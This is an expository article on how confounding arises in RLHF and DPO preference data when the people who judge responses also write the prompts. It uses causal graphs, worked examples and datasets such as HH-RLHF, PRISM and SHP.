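# Confounding in Preference Data When Users Choose Their Own Prompts

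## Preference data, reward models and causal questions

Developers refine language models with human judgements. A person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, and the developers train the model to produce more responses like the ones people pick. Often the person who picks also wrote the prompt. What they want then affects both the prompt they write and the response they prefer. Statisticians call this confounding, and it can lead the model to learn the preferences of these particular users as if they applied to good responses in general.

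Suppose a doctor and a layperson use the same chat assistant. The doctor asks how to adjust the dose of a blood thinner for a patient with failing kidneys, gets two answers, and picks the one dense with clinical terms. The layperson asks why their knee hurts on the stairs and picks the answer in plain words. The developers train one model on both choices. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) describes a similar medical case, in which experts ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon, and like the jargon.

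The training records contain the questions, the answers and the choices, but nothing about the people who made them. In these records, technical questions go with a preference for technical answers, so a model can fit the data well by matching the register of its answer to that of the question. This works as long as only doctors write technical questions. It fails when a patient copies a phrase from a hospital letter and asks what it means, because the prompt looks like a doctor's and the model gives a dense answer that the patient can't use. The wording of the question predicted the preferred answer without causing the preference, because doctors both write technical questions and prefer technical answers.

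### From a label to a fine-tuned model

Each record in a preference dataset contains a prompt x, two responses y and y', and a label L that equals 1 if the person preferred y and 0 if they preferred y'. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual way to produce such a dataset. Developers fine-tune a model on good example answers, sample two responses from it for each prompt, and show the pair to a human labeller.

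The label is a thin record of what the person thought. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that labellers often answer on a graded scale, from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other, and that developers then reduce the answer to a binary signal. The chosen response is also only better than the alternative on the screen. Both may be wrong. (Lambert lists it as an open question whether the person who writes the prompt should be the one who labels the responses. The worry there is sycophancy, meaning that people may reward answers that flatter their own views, which is a different problem from confounding.)

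A 0 or a 1 gives a training procedure little to work with, so developers assume that each response has an unobserved score, the reward r(x, y), and that the gap between two rewards sets the odds of the choice. The standard form of this assumption is the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, which goes back to a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry on paired comparisons:

P(y preferred to y') = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y')), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

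The function σ turns any number into a probability. If the dense answer to the doctor's question has a reward of 1.5 and the plain answer 0.5, the difference is 1. σ(1) is about 0.73, so the formula predicts that people will choose the dense answer about 73% of the time. Equal rewards give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%.

Nobody observes r, so developers train a second network, the reward model, to estimate it. They commonly start from a copy of the language model and add a final layer that outputs a single number. If y⁺ is the response the person chose and y⁻ the one they rejected, training minimises the average over the dataset of

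loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

In the example above, the loss is 0.31 when the person picks the dense answer and 1.31 when they pick the plain one. The loss is higher for labels that the current rewards make unlikely, and training adjusts the rewards to make those labels more likely.

Developers train a pooled reward model on everyone's labels together, without recording who gave each label or with what aim. If many people judged the same two answers to the same prompt and 73% of them chose the dense one, the best-fitting reward difference is 1. That estimate reflects the people who happened to judge that prompt. Real datasets seldom contain many judgements of the same pair, so in practice the reward model fills the gaps by giving similar texts similar rewards.

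Rafailov and colleagues explain that two reward functions predict exactly the same choices if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. For example, adding 10 to the reward of every answer to a technical question doesn't change the gap between any two of those rewards, so the predicted choices stay the same. A reward model therefore can't learn from comparisons between two answers to the same prompt that technical questions are better than plain ones, but it can learn that technical questions call for technical answers, a pattern that serves the patient with the hospital letter badly.

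Once trained, the reward model stands in for the human judges. At this point it helps to regard the language model as a policy, a rule that gives each possible response to a prompt a probability. The developers let the policy π write responses, score them with the reward model, and use reinforcement learning to raise

average reward − β × (divergence of π from π₀).

Here π₀ is the policy before this stage began. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. Developers include the penalty partly because the reward model is reliable only for text similar to its training data. But the penalty restrains only the responses, so users can still type questions that, in the training data, only people with quite different needs had asked. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from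 human feedback, or RLHF.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, needs no separate reward model. They used the fact that the objective above has an exact solution, in which the reward of a response equals β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the difference between two rewards, so the policy itself can go into the Bradley-Terry-Luce formula, and developers can train it on the labels directly:

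loss = −log σ( β log [π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log [π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)] ).

Training on this loss makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one, with the largest adjustments for pairs the policy currently ranks incorrectly. DPO is simpler to run than the two-stage procedure, but it relies on the same records and the same assumption about how people choose. It therefore does not correct for the confounding that arises when users with different preferences judge different prompts.

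### Association and causation

Epidemiologists face this problem whenever doctors decide who gets which treatment. Glymour (2026), in *Causal inference methods for systematic reviews*, illustrates it with a 1986 study that compared open surgery for kidney stones with percutaneous nephrolithotomy (PCNL), a newer and less aggressive procedure. The success rates were as follows.

| Stone size | Open surgery | PCNL |
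|---|---|---|
| Under 2 cm | 93.1% of 87 patients | 86.7% of 270 patients |
| 2 cm or more | 73.0% of 263 patients | 68.8% of 80 patients |
| All stones | 78.0% of 350 patients | 82.6% of 350 patients |

Open surgery had a higher success rate than PCNL for both small and large stones, yet PCNL had a higher success rate overall. Doctors had used surgery for most of the large stones, which are harder to clear, and PCNL for most of the small ones. The bottom row therefore compares mostly hard cases with mostly easy ones. About 51% of the 700 patients had small stones. If stone size was the only thing that affected both the doctors' choice and the outcome, surgery would have succeeded in about 83% of cases if all 700 patients had undergone it, and PCNL in about 78%.

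A causal graph is a diagram in which each variable is a point and an arrow runs from a cause to its direct effect. In the kidney stone study, an arrow from treatment to success represents the effect the doctors want to measure. Two more arrows run from stone size, one to treatment and one to success. Stone size is a common cause of both, which makes it a confounder. Hernán and Robins (2024), in the textbook *Causal Inference*, define confounding as the bias that common causes of treatment and outcome produce. They object to calling the resulting association spurious. Patients who had PCNL did fare better overall, and that fact helps predict how a PCNL patient will do, but it doesn't measure the effect of the procedure.

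The procedure's effect is defined in terms of potential outcomes. Each patient has one outcome that would follow surgery and another that would follow PCNL, but only one of them occurs. A causal effect compares the same population under both treatments, while an association compares two different groups within the population. The two can differ greatly. In a hypothetical case from Hernán and Robins, aspirin halves the risk of death over five years, but people who take it die one and a half times as often as people who don't, because doctors prescribe it to patients at high risk. A doctor who mistook the second figure for the drug's effect would withhold aspirin from the patients it helps.

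A job-training programme is a closer parallel to users choosing their own prompts, because kidney patients mostly do not choose their own operation. *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025), which compares the main causal frameworks, uses such a programme as an example throughout. People with more schooling or stronger motivation are more likely to enrol, and also more likely to find work whether they enrol or not. Asking what the programme does means imagining that an outside rule replaces people's own decision to enrol, while everything else about them stays the same.

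### Reading preference data causally

*Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency, 2024) applies causal inference to data that pair a single text with a number, such as a rating or a count of upvotes. The text is the treatment and the reader's response is the outcome. The goal is to estimate the average response if everyone in the population read the text, which can differ from the average among the people who chose to read it. In the paper's example, people who use hate speech are more likely to seek it out and rate it well, so a model trained on the ratings may go on producing some of it.

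Kobalczyk and van der Schaar apply the same reasoning to comparisons, with the whole triple (x, y, y') as the treatment and the label L as the outcome. The treatment has to include the prompt because people judge a response by how well it answers the prompt, and brevity that suits a summary may ruin a story. The potential outcome L(x; y, y') is the label a person would give to that triple, whether or not they ever saw it. Each user labels only a few of a practically endless number of triples, so almost all potential outcomes remain unknown, and a reward model is useful only to the extent that it predicts them.

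There are two averages here that look alike on paper:

- E[L | x, y, y'] is the share of people who preferred y among those who actually judged the triple.
- E[L(x; y, y')] is the share who would prefer y if a researcher gave the triple to everyone.

A pooled reward model estimates the share of people who prefer one answer among those who judged, which can differ widely from the share in the whole population. As an invented example, suppose a technical question has a dense answer y and a plain answer y', and 90% of doctors and 20% of laypeople would prefer the dense one. Doctors make up 10% of all users but wrote 80% of the prompts of this kind. Among the people who judged the answers, the share preferring the dense one is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76. If everyone judged them, it would be 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27. Under the Bradley-Terry-Luce formula, these shares correspond to reward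 differences of about +1.15 and −0.99, so the preferred answer changes solely because the mix of doctors and laypeople does.

For a developer who expects the same mix of people to keep asking this question, 0.76 is the right forecast of how often they will prefer the dense answer. It is wrong as a measure of what users in general would choose. Neither average is much use to the patient with the hospital letter, for whom the relevant figure is the 20% among laypeople. To find that figure, a developer has to separate people by their objective, usually written C, which is what they judge responses for, including the needs and expertise behind it. When users write their own prompts, the causal graph has an arrow from C to the prompt as well as a path from C through the rewards to the label.

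When people judge responses to their own prompts, a developer may want to use those judgements to infer what people with a given objective would prefer on prompts they did not choose. What the developer can infer depends on assumptions about who judges which texts. Whether the developer needs to make this inference depends on who will use the finished model and with what prompts.

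## How prompts come to depend on users' goals and on the model

A doctor and a layperson ask an assistant different questions because they need different things. Preference datasets contain other links between what people want and what they ask, and developers create some of them. Prompt choice is called endogenous when the people who judge the responses also choose the prompts, so the prompts depend on their objectives and on the model they are using. Sometimes a researcher tells people what to aim for. Otherwise, people follow their own interests or post in a forum with its own standards for a good answer. People also write their prompts differently when they are given a different model.

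### Goals that researchers assign

The simplest case is HH-RLHF, a dataset that Anthropic built to train a helpful and harmless assistant. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how crowdworkers chatted with language models through two versions of one interface. In the helpfulness version, workers asked for advice, information or a piece of writing, saw two responses, and picked the more helpful and honest one. In the red-teaming version, they tried to make the model produce something harmful, such as a plan for a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful response. Training treats the response they didn't pick in this version as the better one.

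The task therefore fixed both the kind of request and the standard of judgement. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measure this with the matching rate ρ, the share of examples whose prompt type fits the objective behind the label. HH-RLHF necessarily has a ρ of 1.0, because they define an example's prompt type by the half of the dataset it came from, and each half has a single objective.

The helpfulness and harmlessness prompts overlap a little. Partway through the project, Anthropic sent its regular workers a list of things to try. For the helpfulness task, it suggested some requests that only look bad, such as turning an angry email full of curses into a friendly one. For the harmlessness task, it suggested asking for important information and counting a wrong answer as harmful. In the helpfulness instructions, Anthropic also told workers that a good assistant politely refuses highly inappropriate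 requests, so workers in that task applied some of the harmlessness standard too. Even so, Siththaranjan and colleagues found in a 2024 analysis that the prompts in the two halves differ substantially, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar build on that analysis.

The workers differed between tasks, as did the instructions. Early in the project, about 20 prolific workers supplied about 80% of the data. Anthropic later kept a select group of around 30 for its priority tasks and assigned a second pool mainly to red-teaming. It also warned red-teamers about upsetting content and often invited them to switch to the helpfulness task, so those who stayed were presumably the least bothered by such content.

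Anthropic collected the data in three stages, with better models at each stage.

| Source of the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Initial model, with an early reward model selecting the best of several samples | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Models trained with RLHF, updated about once a week | 22,000 | 0 |

About 95% of the red-teaming comparisons come from the first stage, compared with 37% of the helpfulness comparisons. In this dataset, the objective predicts both what the prompt asks and how good the responses are.

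In a conversation, the response a worker picks becomes part of what the model answers next, so from the second turn on, the prompt also includes the results of that worker's earlier choices. A typical conversation contains about four comparisons. Bai and colleagues note that helpfulness conversations tended to improve as they went on, while red-teaming conversations got worse. They later regretted the second pattern because the data contained few examples of thoughtful replies to harmful requests, and they recommended that others have workers pick the better response in both tasks.

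### Topics that people choose

Users of an ordinary chat assistant get no such instructions, so any link between objective and prompt has to come from the users themselves. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) looked for such a link in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They recruited 1,500 English-speaking participants, born in 75 countries, and recorded 8,011 conversations with 21 language models between 22 November and 22 December 2023. They first surveyed participants about their background and values, then asked each for six conversations: two about anything, two about something important to them, and two about something controversial in their community or country. Participants wrote their own opening prompts and rated answers from up to four models on a sliding scale.

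To find out who asked about what, Kirk and colleagues turned each opening prompt into a list of 768 numbers, using a model that gives similar numbers to texts with similar meanings. They compressed the lists to 20 numbers and ran a clustering algorithm, which sorted 70% of the prompts into 22 topics, including abortion, job search, climate change and cooking. The other 30% fitted no cluster. For each topic they then estimated a linear regression of this form:

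probability of choosing the topic = constant + gender + age + birth region + ethnicity + religion + conversation type.

Each coefficient measures how much more or less likely one group (such as women) is to choose the topic than a reference group (such as men), with the other variables held equal. After controlling for conversation type, 11% of the coefficients were significant at the 99% level. About 1% would be significant by chance if identity had no bearing on topic, so there is some association between the two. Women and non-binary participants discussed gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men did. Older people discussed elections and travel more than younger people, Black participants discussed climate change less than White participants, and people from every other region asked about abortion less than Americans did.

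Most of the demographic coefficients were not significant, though, and the number that were doesn't show how large the differences are. Conversation type, which was set by a one-sentence instruction, was more consistently associated with topic than demographics were, and was significant for every topic except climate change. Participants wrote more about abortion and the Israel-Palestine conflict when Kirk and colleagues asked for controversy, and more about recipes, travel and popular culture when the choice was open.

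Kirk and colleagues also examined small neighbourhoods of prompts with nearly the same meaning. In 84% of them, the mix of demographic groups was at least as varied as random sampling would produce. In one neighbourhood, seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked versions of "Does God exist?" So people with different backgrounds often ask the same thing. Participants still disagreed about the answers to almost identical prompts, which means the disagreements in PRISM do not come only from differences in what people asked.

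This evidence concerns demographic identity, which is a rough substitute for a user's goal. The regression has no variable for expertise, so it doesn't distinguish a retired nurse from a retired plumber of the same age, gender, religion, ethnicity and birthplace. PRISM was also designed to collect opinions on contested issues rather than everyday requests for help, where expertise probably matters more. The data are three years old, from a time when few participants used a language model daily.

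Even a moderate link between people and topics can mislead a researcher who compares models. Kirk and colleagues give an example in which men ask about aliens more than women do and GPT-4 answers those questions poorly. Men would then rate GPT-4 lower even if they judged every answer exactly as women do. Suppose everyone gives a model 80 points for its answers about cooking and 40 for its answers about politics. A group that asks about cooking three times out of four will give it an average of 70, and a group that asks about politics three times out of four will give it 50. The 20-point gap comes entirely from their choice of topics.

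As a precaution, Kirk and colleagues ranked the models on a subset of 6,669 conversations in which every participant contributed equally to the three conversation types. The rankings still varied by conversation type. Zephyr-7b, a small open model, did well in controversial conversations but not in unguided ones, and claude-2 did the reverse. Rankings also varied by region. Mistral-7b ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa than it did overall, and llama-7b ranked seven places lower among those from Asia. Balancing the conversation types doesn't guarantee that topics are balanced within each type, so some of these regional differences may still reflect what people asked about. The researchers are somewhat reassured by the shared neighbourhoods, where different groups did ask the same questions.

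### Communities with their own standards

Some preference data come from public forums, where the person who asks a question is usually not the one who judges the answers. Ethayarajh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built the Stanford Human Preferences Dataset (SHP) from 385,000 preferences in 18 subreddits (forums on Reddit), on subjects from baking to legal advice. Each example pairs a question with two comments that answer it, and votes determine which comment is labeled as preferred. Early comments collect more votes simply because more people see them, so the researchers counted a comment as preferred only if it had the higher score despite appearing later.

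Here the forum does the work that the individual's objective does in a chat. A subreddit attracts certain questions, its members write the answers, and its members vote on them. In askhistorians, strict moderators expect answers to cite sources. Someone who asks about Roman roads there will get answers with citations, and readers who came for that kind of answer will vote on them. The community affects the prompt, both responses and the label, whereas in a chat the user has no hand in the first pair of responses except through the prompt. (The votes are not independent judgements either. Reddit displays the scores, and people tend to upvote comments that already have high ones.)

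A reward model trained on all 18 subreddits predicts the preferred comment 72% to 73% of the time. Ethayarajh and colleagues warn, however, that a model trained on one subreddit will do badly on an unrelated one, for example if it is trained on cooking questions and tested on answers about cars. Such a failure could come from the subreddits' different norms or from their different topics.

In *ComPO*, Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024) came closer to isolating norms. They collected more than a million preferences from 187 subreddits and grouped forums that discuss similar things but differ in values or rules. Their history group, for instance, includes r/AskHistorians and r/History, which receive similar questions, but only r/AskHistorians requires detailed answers with sources. Within each group, they trained one reward model with the subreddit's name added to the question and another without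 the name. The accuracies on new comment pairs were as follows:

| Group of subreddits | Without the name | With the name |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 63.3% | 64.5% |
| History | 64.1% | 65.2% |
| Politics | 63.4% | 64.2% |
| Finance | 65.7% | 66.0% |
| Science | 66.1% | 66.2% |

The gains are small, perhaps because these communities mostly agree about which answers are good, or because the wording of a question already reveals which community it came from, so the subreddit name adds little. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the name is redundant in the subreddits where it didn't help. If the wording of the question makes it redundant, a small gain would point to a strong link between community and prompt, but we can't tell from these accuracies which explanation is right. *ComPO* does show that communities differ in ways that matter to readers, since human judges preferred the answers of language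 models trained with the right subreddit name.

A later method, *PrefPalette* (2025), scores comments on a set of attributes and weights each attribute according to the context. It predicted votes better than earlier methods, particularly in communities with well-established norms. This is consistent with such norms affecting votes, but it doesn't measure how much they affect the questions.

### Prompts that change with the model

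The model also influences what people write, because they learn what it can do and adjust. This effect is hard to see in usage records, since the people who move to a new model early may have written differently all along. Random assignment removes that problem. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2025) reports a December 2023 experiment that randomly assigned each participant to an image generator, which was either DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 in which GPT-4 silently rewrote each prompt. Participants saw a target picture and had 25 minutes to reproduce it as closely as they could, with at least ten prompts. They earned $4, and the top fifth earned another $8. The analysis covers 1,893 people and 18,560 prompts.

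Participants using DALL-E 3 wrote prompts that were 24% longer on average than those of participants using DALL-E 2, and the gap widened as they went on. The extra words seem to have added information, because nouns and adjectives made up nearly the same share of the text in both groups. DALL-E 3 users also built on their previous prompts more often than DALL-E 2 users, who were more likely to start over.

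Jahani and colleagues measured success by how similar the generated image was to the target, using a neural network that represents images as lists of numbers. DALL-E 3 users scored 0.0164 higher, or about 0.19 standard deviations. To find out how much of this difference came from the prompts, they later ran each group's prompts on both models.

| Prompts written for | Images generated by | Gain over DALL-E 2 with its own prompts |
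|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | DALL-E 3 | 0.0084 |
| DALL-E 3 | DALL-E 3 | 0.0164 |
| DALL-E 3 | DALL-E 2 | 0.0020 (not significant) |

Switching to DALL-E 3 while keeping the old prompts accounts for 51% of the improvement. The new prompts account for another 48%, though this estimate is less precise (p = 0.024). Those same prompts had no clear benefit when used with DALL-E 2, because people had adapted them to the model they were using. Automatic rewriting by GPT-4 cancelled 58% of DALL-E 3's advantage, often because it added details that the participant hadn't asked for.

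This experiment is good evidence that the model people use can affect the prompts they write, since the two groups differed only by chance in everything except the model. It doesn't show whether people with different objectives write different prompts, because everyone was given the same objective. It also lasted under half an hour and tested one upgrade between image models that are now old. Jahani and colleagues leave open whether people adapt to text models in the same way.

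Recent studies of chat logs suggest that prompts to text models also change, but less consistently. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) compared 1,000 publicly shared ChatGPT prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. The largest change, of 14.9 percentage points, was from spelling out the requested action to leaving ChatGPT to infer it. DALL-E 3 users had responded to a better model by specifying more, while these ChatGPT users seem to have responded by specifying less. Both responses make sense, because someone copying a picture gains from every detail the model can use, while someone who wants an email fixed can paste it in and rely on the model to infer the request.

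*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found that Bing Copilot users sent about 1.5 times as many messages per conversation at the end of the study period as at the start. Their messages became more complex by about the same factor, and they attempted more complex tasks. But in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, users over time sent slightly fewer messages per conversation and wrote slightly shorter sentences in English. A trend across a whole service may also come from a change in who uses it, which is an obvious risk when comparing 2023 with 2025.

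Following the same people over time avoids part of this difficulty. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) examines 246 users who had more than three sessions with GPT-3.5 and then more than three with GPT-4. The results suggest that switching models may lead people to start experimenting again with how they phrase requests. These users chose to try the new model, so the comparison is weaker than one based on random assignment.

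A model can also affect the next prompt directly by suggesting it. In *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), the share of conversations in which users followed at least one of the model's suggestions rose from about 11% to almost 50% after the release of GPT-4o. If ChatGPT offers to turn an answer into a table and the user says yes, the log contains a request that the user might never have thought to make. If a developer later collects a preference on that turn, the prompt will reflect what the model tends to offer as well as what the user needs.

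### Changes between rounds of collection

Developers often collect preferences in rounds, retrain the model after each one, and use the new model to collect the next. They may also change the prompts on purpose. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta gathered more than a million comparisons in 14 weekly batches and sought more conversations with several turns over time. As the models improved, annotators more often rated two responses as about equally good and less often rated one as significantly better.

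*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds, each with new preference annotations. As the model improved, Meta made the prompts more complex to target areas where the model still lagged. Annotators talked with the models and compared two responses at each turn, usually from two different models. Meta trained its reward model on all the preference data it had so far but used mainly the latest batches for DPO. Because the reward model's data span several rounds, they will tend to pair simpler prompts with responses from weaker models and more complex prompts with responses from stronger ones.

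Workers' prompts can also change without any such plan. At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues discouraged repetition and suspected that people who had done the task many times turned to more esoteric conversations. Their pool of workers also changed during the project. Differences between early and late rounds may therefore come from changes in the model, the instructions, the workers' experience or the pool of workers, and these causes can't be distinguished in a dataset that records only prompts, responses and labels.

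### How strong the links are

Assigning goals to users creates by far the strongest link between objective and prompt. In HH-RLHF, the task determines both, and the few requests that could have belonged to either the helpfulness or the harmlessness half hardly weaken the link. Changes between rounds can strengthen it if the mix of tasks also changes, as it did when Anthropic stopped collecting red-teaming comparisons.

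Community norms come second, with less certainty. Each SHP question belongs to one subreddit, and most of the subreddits have their own subject, so community and topic are closely correlated. It is unclear how much communities differ in what they value when they discuss the same subject. *ComPO* reports a gain of about one percentage point at most, which is compatible with either a weak or a strong link.

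Self-selection by identity ranks third because PRISM found that identity was detectably associated with topic, but that different groups discussed many of the same topics. Selection by expertise could be much stronger, but Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's medical example is hypothetical, and PRISM did not test anything like it.

Adaptation to the model comes last, even though it has the best causal evidence, because Jahani and colleagues gave every participant the same kind of goal. They showed that the model affects the prompt. Adaptation would add to the link between goal and prompt if people with different goals used different models or adapted differently to the same model, but none of these studies tested that.

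## When the dependence becomes confounding

Confounding arises only if the objective affects both the prompt and the judgement of the answers, so a link between what people want and what they ask doesn't by itself distort a reward model. In Kirk and colleagues' example, men ask about aliens more often than women do. If men and women judge every answer about aliens in the same way, the estimated preferences don't depend on who asked. Men gave GPT-4 lower ratings in that example only because their average covered different prompts, whereas a reward model compares two answers to the same prompt.

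### The causal graph

Write C for the objective, X for the prompt, Y and Y' for the two responses and L for the label. When people write their own prompts, the graph has these arrows:

C → X, C → L, X → (Y, Y') → L.

In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's medical example, C is the user's expertise. Expertise leads the user to ask about a niche topic (C → X), and the niche question leads the model to answer in jargon (X → Y, Y'). The label depends on the two answers and on how much the user likes jargon (C → L). The prompt also affects the label directly, but the treatment is the whole triple (x, y, y'), so this effect is part of what the developer wants to measure.

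The problem comes from the path X ← C → L, which causal researchers call a back-door path because it starts with an arrow pointing into the treatment, X. This path makes niche prompts correlate with a taste for jargon, even though asking a niche question doesn't change anyone's taste.

Now suppose a researcher hands out the prompts by lottery. The lottery replaces the user's own choice, so the arrow C → X disappears and the rest of the graph stays:

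C → L, X → (Y, Y') → L.

Unlike laypeople, experts still like jargon. But a niche prompt is no more likely to reach an expert than any other prompt is, so expertise is no longer a confounder, though it still affects the label.

*Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) draws the confounded graph for HH-RLHF, with the worker's task as the common cause. For the Reddit dataset SHP, it adds an arrow from the subreddit to the responses, because the subreddit's members write them. The graph for a chat assistant that stores facts about its users would need a similar arrow, since those facts can change the assistant's answers to the same prompt.

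### What a pooled reward model learns

Take everyone who judged a particular triple and sort them by objective. The overall share who preferred y is the average of the shares within each objective, weighted by how common that objective was among the judges:

P(L=1 | x, y, y') = Σ_c P(c | x) P(L=1 | x, y, y', c).

Strictly, the weights are P(c | x, y, y'), the mix of objectives among people who judged that exact triple. If one model writes both responses from the prompt alone, the responses add no information about the judge beyond the prompt, and the weights reduce to P(c | x). Le and colleagues point out that this simplification works for HH-RLHF but not for SHP.

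Under the lottery, everyone is equally likely to see each prompt, so the weights are the shares of each objective in the whole population:

P(L(x; y, y')=1) = Σ_c P(c) P(L=1 | x, y, y', c).

Subtracting one average from the other gives the confounding bias:

bias = Σ_c [P(c | x) − P(c)] P(L=1 | x, y, y', c).

The bias is zero if the prompt doesn't predict the objective, because every bracket is then zero. It is also zero if people with different objectives would label the triple the same way, because the brackets add up to zero.

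Suppose half the judges care about helpfulness and half about safety. Half the prompts are ordinary and half are risky, and the matching rate ρ is the share of risky prompts that come from safety judges. For a risky prompt, the model offers one response that complies and one that refuses. Helpfulness judges prefer compliance with probability 0.9 and safety judges with probability 0.1. The pooled share of comparisons on risky prompts that favor compliance is therefore (1 − ρ) × 0.9 + ρ × 0.1. At ρ = 0.9, this is 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18.

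A pooled reward model turns a share p into a reward difference of log[p / (1 − p)], the inverse of the Bradley-Terry-Luce formula.

| How judges get risky prompts | Safety judges among them | Share preferring compliance | Reward of compliance minus reward of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| By lottery (ρ = 0.5) | 50% | 0.50 | 0 |
| Mostly by their own choice (ρ = 0.9) | 90% | 0.18 | −1.52 |
| Entirely by their own choice (ρ = 1) | 100% | 0.10 | −2.20 |

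The people and their preferences are the same in all three rows. At ρ = 0.9, the bias is −0.32. Its magnitude is the 40-point excess of safety judges multiplied by the 80-point disagreement between the groups, so even a strong link between objective and prompt adds little bias where people nearly agree, while a weak link can matter where they disagree sharply.

The pooled model's reward difference of −1.52 matches neither group of judges in the example. The difference is +2.20 for helpfulness judges and −2.20 for safety judges, with a weighted average of −1.76. The pooled model gives −1.52 because it averages the judges' choices before converting them to rewards. At ρ = 1, the pooled figure is exactly right for safety judges, but the data contain no helpfulness judgements of risky prompts, and more data of the same kind wouldn't supply any. The figure a developer should use depends on what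 the model is for.

The two averages are easy to confuse. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure that picks a user and then draws prompts from that user's distribution. But it treats the probability that people prefer y, given the prompt, as an average over all users. The paper says this assumption is good only if the raters represent the target users, but representative raters aren't enough when users choose their prompts. A panel can match the target population exactly overall even if safety judges make up 90% of the raters on the risky prompts.

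### Why the error takes the form of an interaction

Two answers to the same prompt share any reward that depends on the prompt alone, so confounding can't teach a reward model that risky prompts are bad. Split the reward into a prompt-only term g(x) and a term h(x, y) that also depends on the response, and g cancels:

r(x, y) − r(x, y') = [g(x) + h(x, y)] − [g(x) + h(x, y')] = h(x, y) − h(x, y').

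A prompt feature can affect this difference only by changing how much a response feature seems to be worth, which statisticians call an interaction.

A small reward model with two features makes it concrete. Let T(x) be 1 for a technical prompt and 0 for a plain one, let D(y) be 1 for a dense answer and 0 for a plain one, and let the reward be

r(x, y) = a·T(x) + b·D(y) + d·T(x)·D(y).

The reward of a dense answer minus that of a plain answer is b + d·T(x), since a cancels. Suppose half the users are doctors and half are laypeople. Whatever the prompt, doctors prefer the dense answer 90% of the time and laypeople 10% of the time. Doctors write 90% of the technical prompts, and laypeople write 90% of the nontechnical ones. The pooled share preferring the dense answer is then 0.82 for technical prompts and 0.18 for nontechnical ones, so the best fit is b = −1.52 and d = 3.03. If prompts were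 assigned at random, b and d would both be 0. The reward model learns to favor dense answers to technical prompts and plain answers to nontechnical ones, even though no user's preference depends on the prompt.

Some interactions are real, though. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar contrast summarisation with creative writing. A person may well want a short answer when asking for a summary and a long one when asking for a story. The prompt changes the value of brevity here, so a reward model that left out this interaction would be worse.

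Suppose 82% of judges prefer the shorter response to a summary request and 18% prefer the shorter response to a story request. Each person's preference may depend on the task. Or some people may prefer short responses to everything and mostly ask for summaries, while others prefer long responses to everything and mostly ask for stories. Both explanations give every label the same probability, so a pooled reward model fits the labels equally well under either. But the explanations predict different preferences when someone who prefers short summaries asks for a story.

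Bulbulia (2024), in *Methods in causal inference. Part 2*, explains that several causal graphs are usually compatible with the same data. In his example, childhood deprivation affects both how much education people get and how much a government education initiative changes their recycling. A researcher who records only people's education will find that the initiative's effect varies with it, but among people with the same level of deprivation, the effect does not vary with education. Confounded prompts can have the same structure, with the prompt's wording in place of education and the user's objective in place of deprivation.

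(Whether there is an interaction also depends on the scale, as Bulbulia shows. An extra reward difference of 1 moves a 50% preference to 73% but a 90% preference only to 96%. A researcher who compares percentages will see two different effects where the reward model has one.)

To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher could watch the same person judge both summaries and stories, or have people with different tastes judge responses to the same prompt. The first comparison requires the developer to know which labels came from the same person, which a dataset of prompts, responses and labels doesn't show. Ordinary usage data seldom allow the second. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examines votes from Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers to a prompt. Among model pairs with at least 200 decisive votes, more than 99.9% of the combinations of a prompt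 and a model pair had only one judgement.

### Where the model itself comes in

The model version, V, affects the prompts people write, as the experiment with DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 showed, and it also generates the responses. This adds the arrows V → X and V → (Y, Y') to the graph. If a new version doesn't change how a person with a given objective would judge a given triple, V can affect the label only through the triple. V then causes the treatment but has no separate effect on the outcome, so it isn't a confounder in its own right.

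It can still change what the reward model learns, because it can change who writes which prompts. By Bayes' rule,

P(c | x, v) = P(x | c, v) P(c | v) / P(x | v).

In the earlier example with ρ = 0.9, 10% of helpfulness judges' prompts and 90% of safety judges' prompts are risky. Suppose a new version gives good answers about computer security, and helpfulness judges start asking how particular attacks work, which raises the risky share of their prompts to 30%. Safety judges' prompts don't change, so their share of the risky prompts falls from 90% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 75%. The pooled preference for compliance rises from 0.18 to 0.30, and the reward difference shrinks from −1.52 to −0.85. A developer who compared the two rounds might mistakenly think that people had become more relaxed about risk. If the new version had multiplied both groups' rates of risky prompts by the same factor, the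 pooled preference wouldn't have changed.

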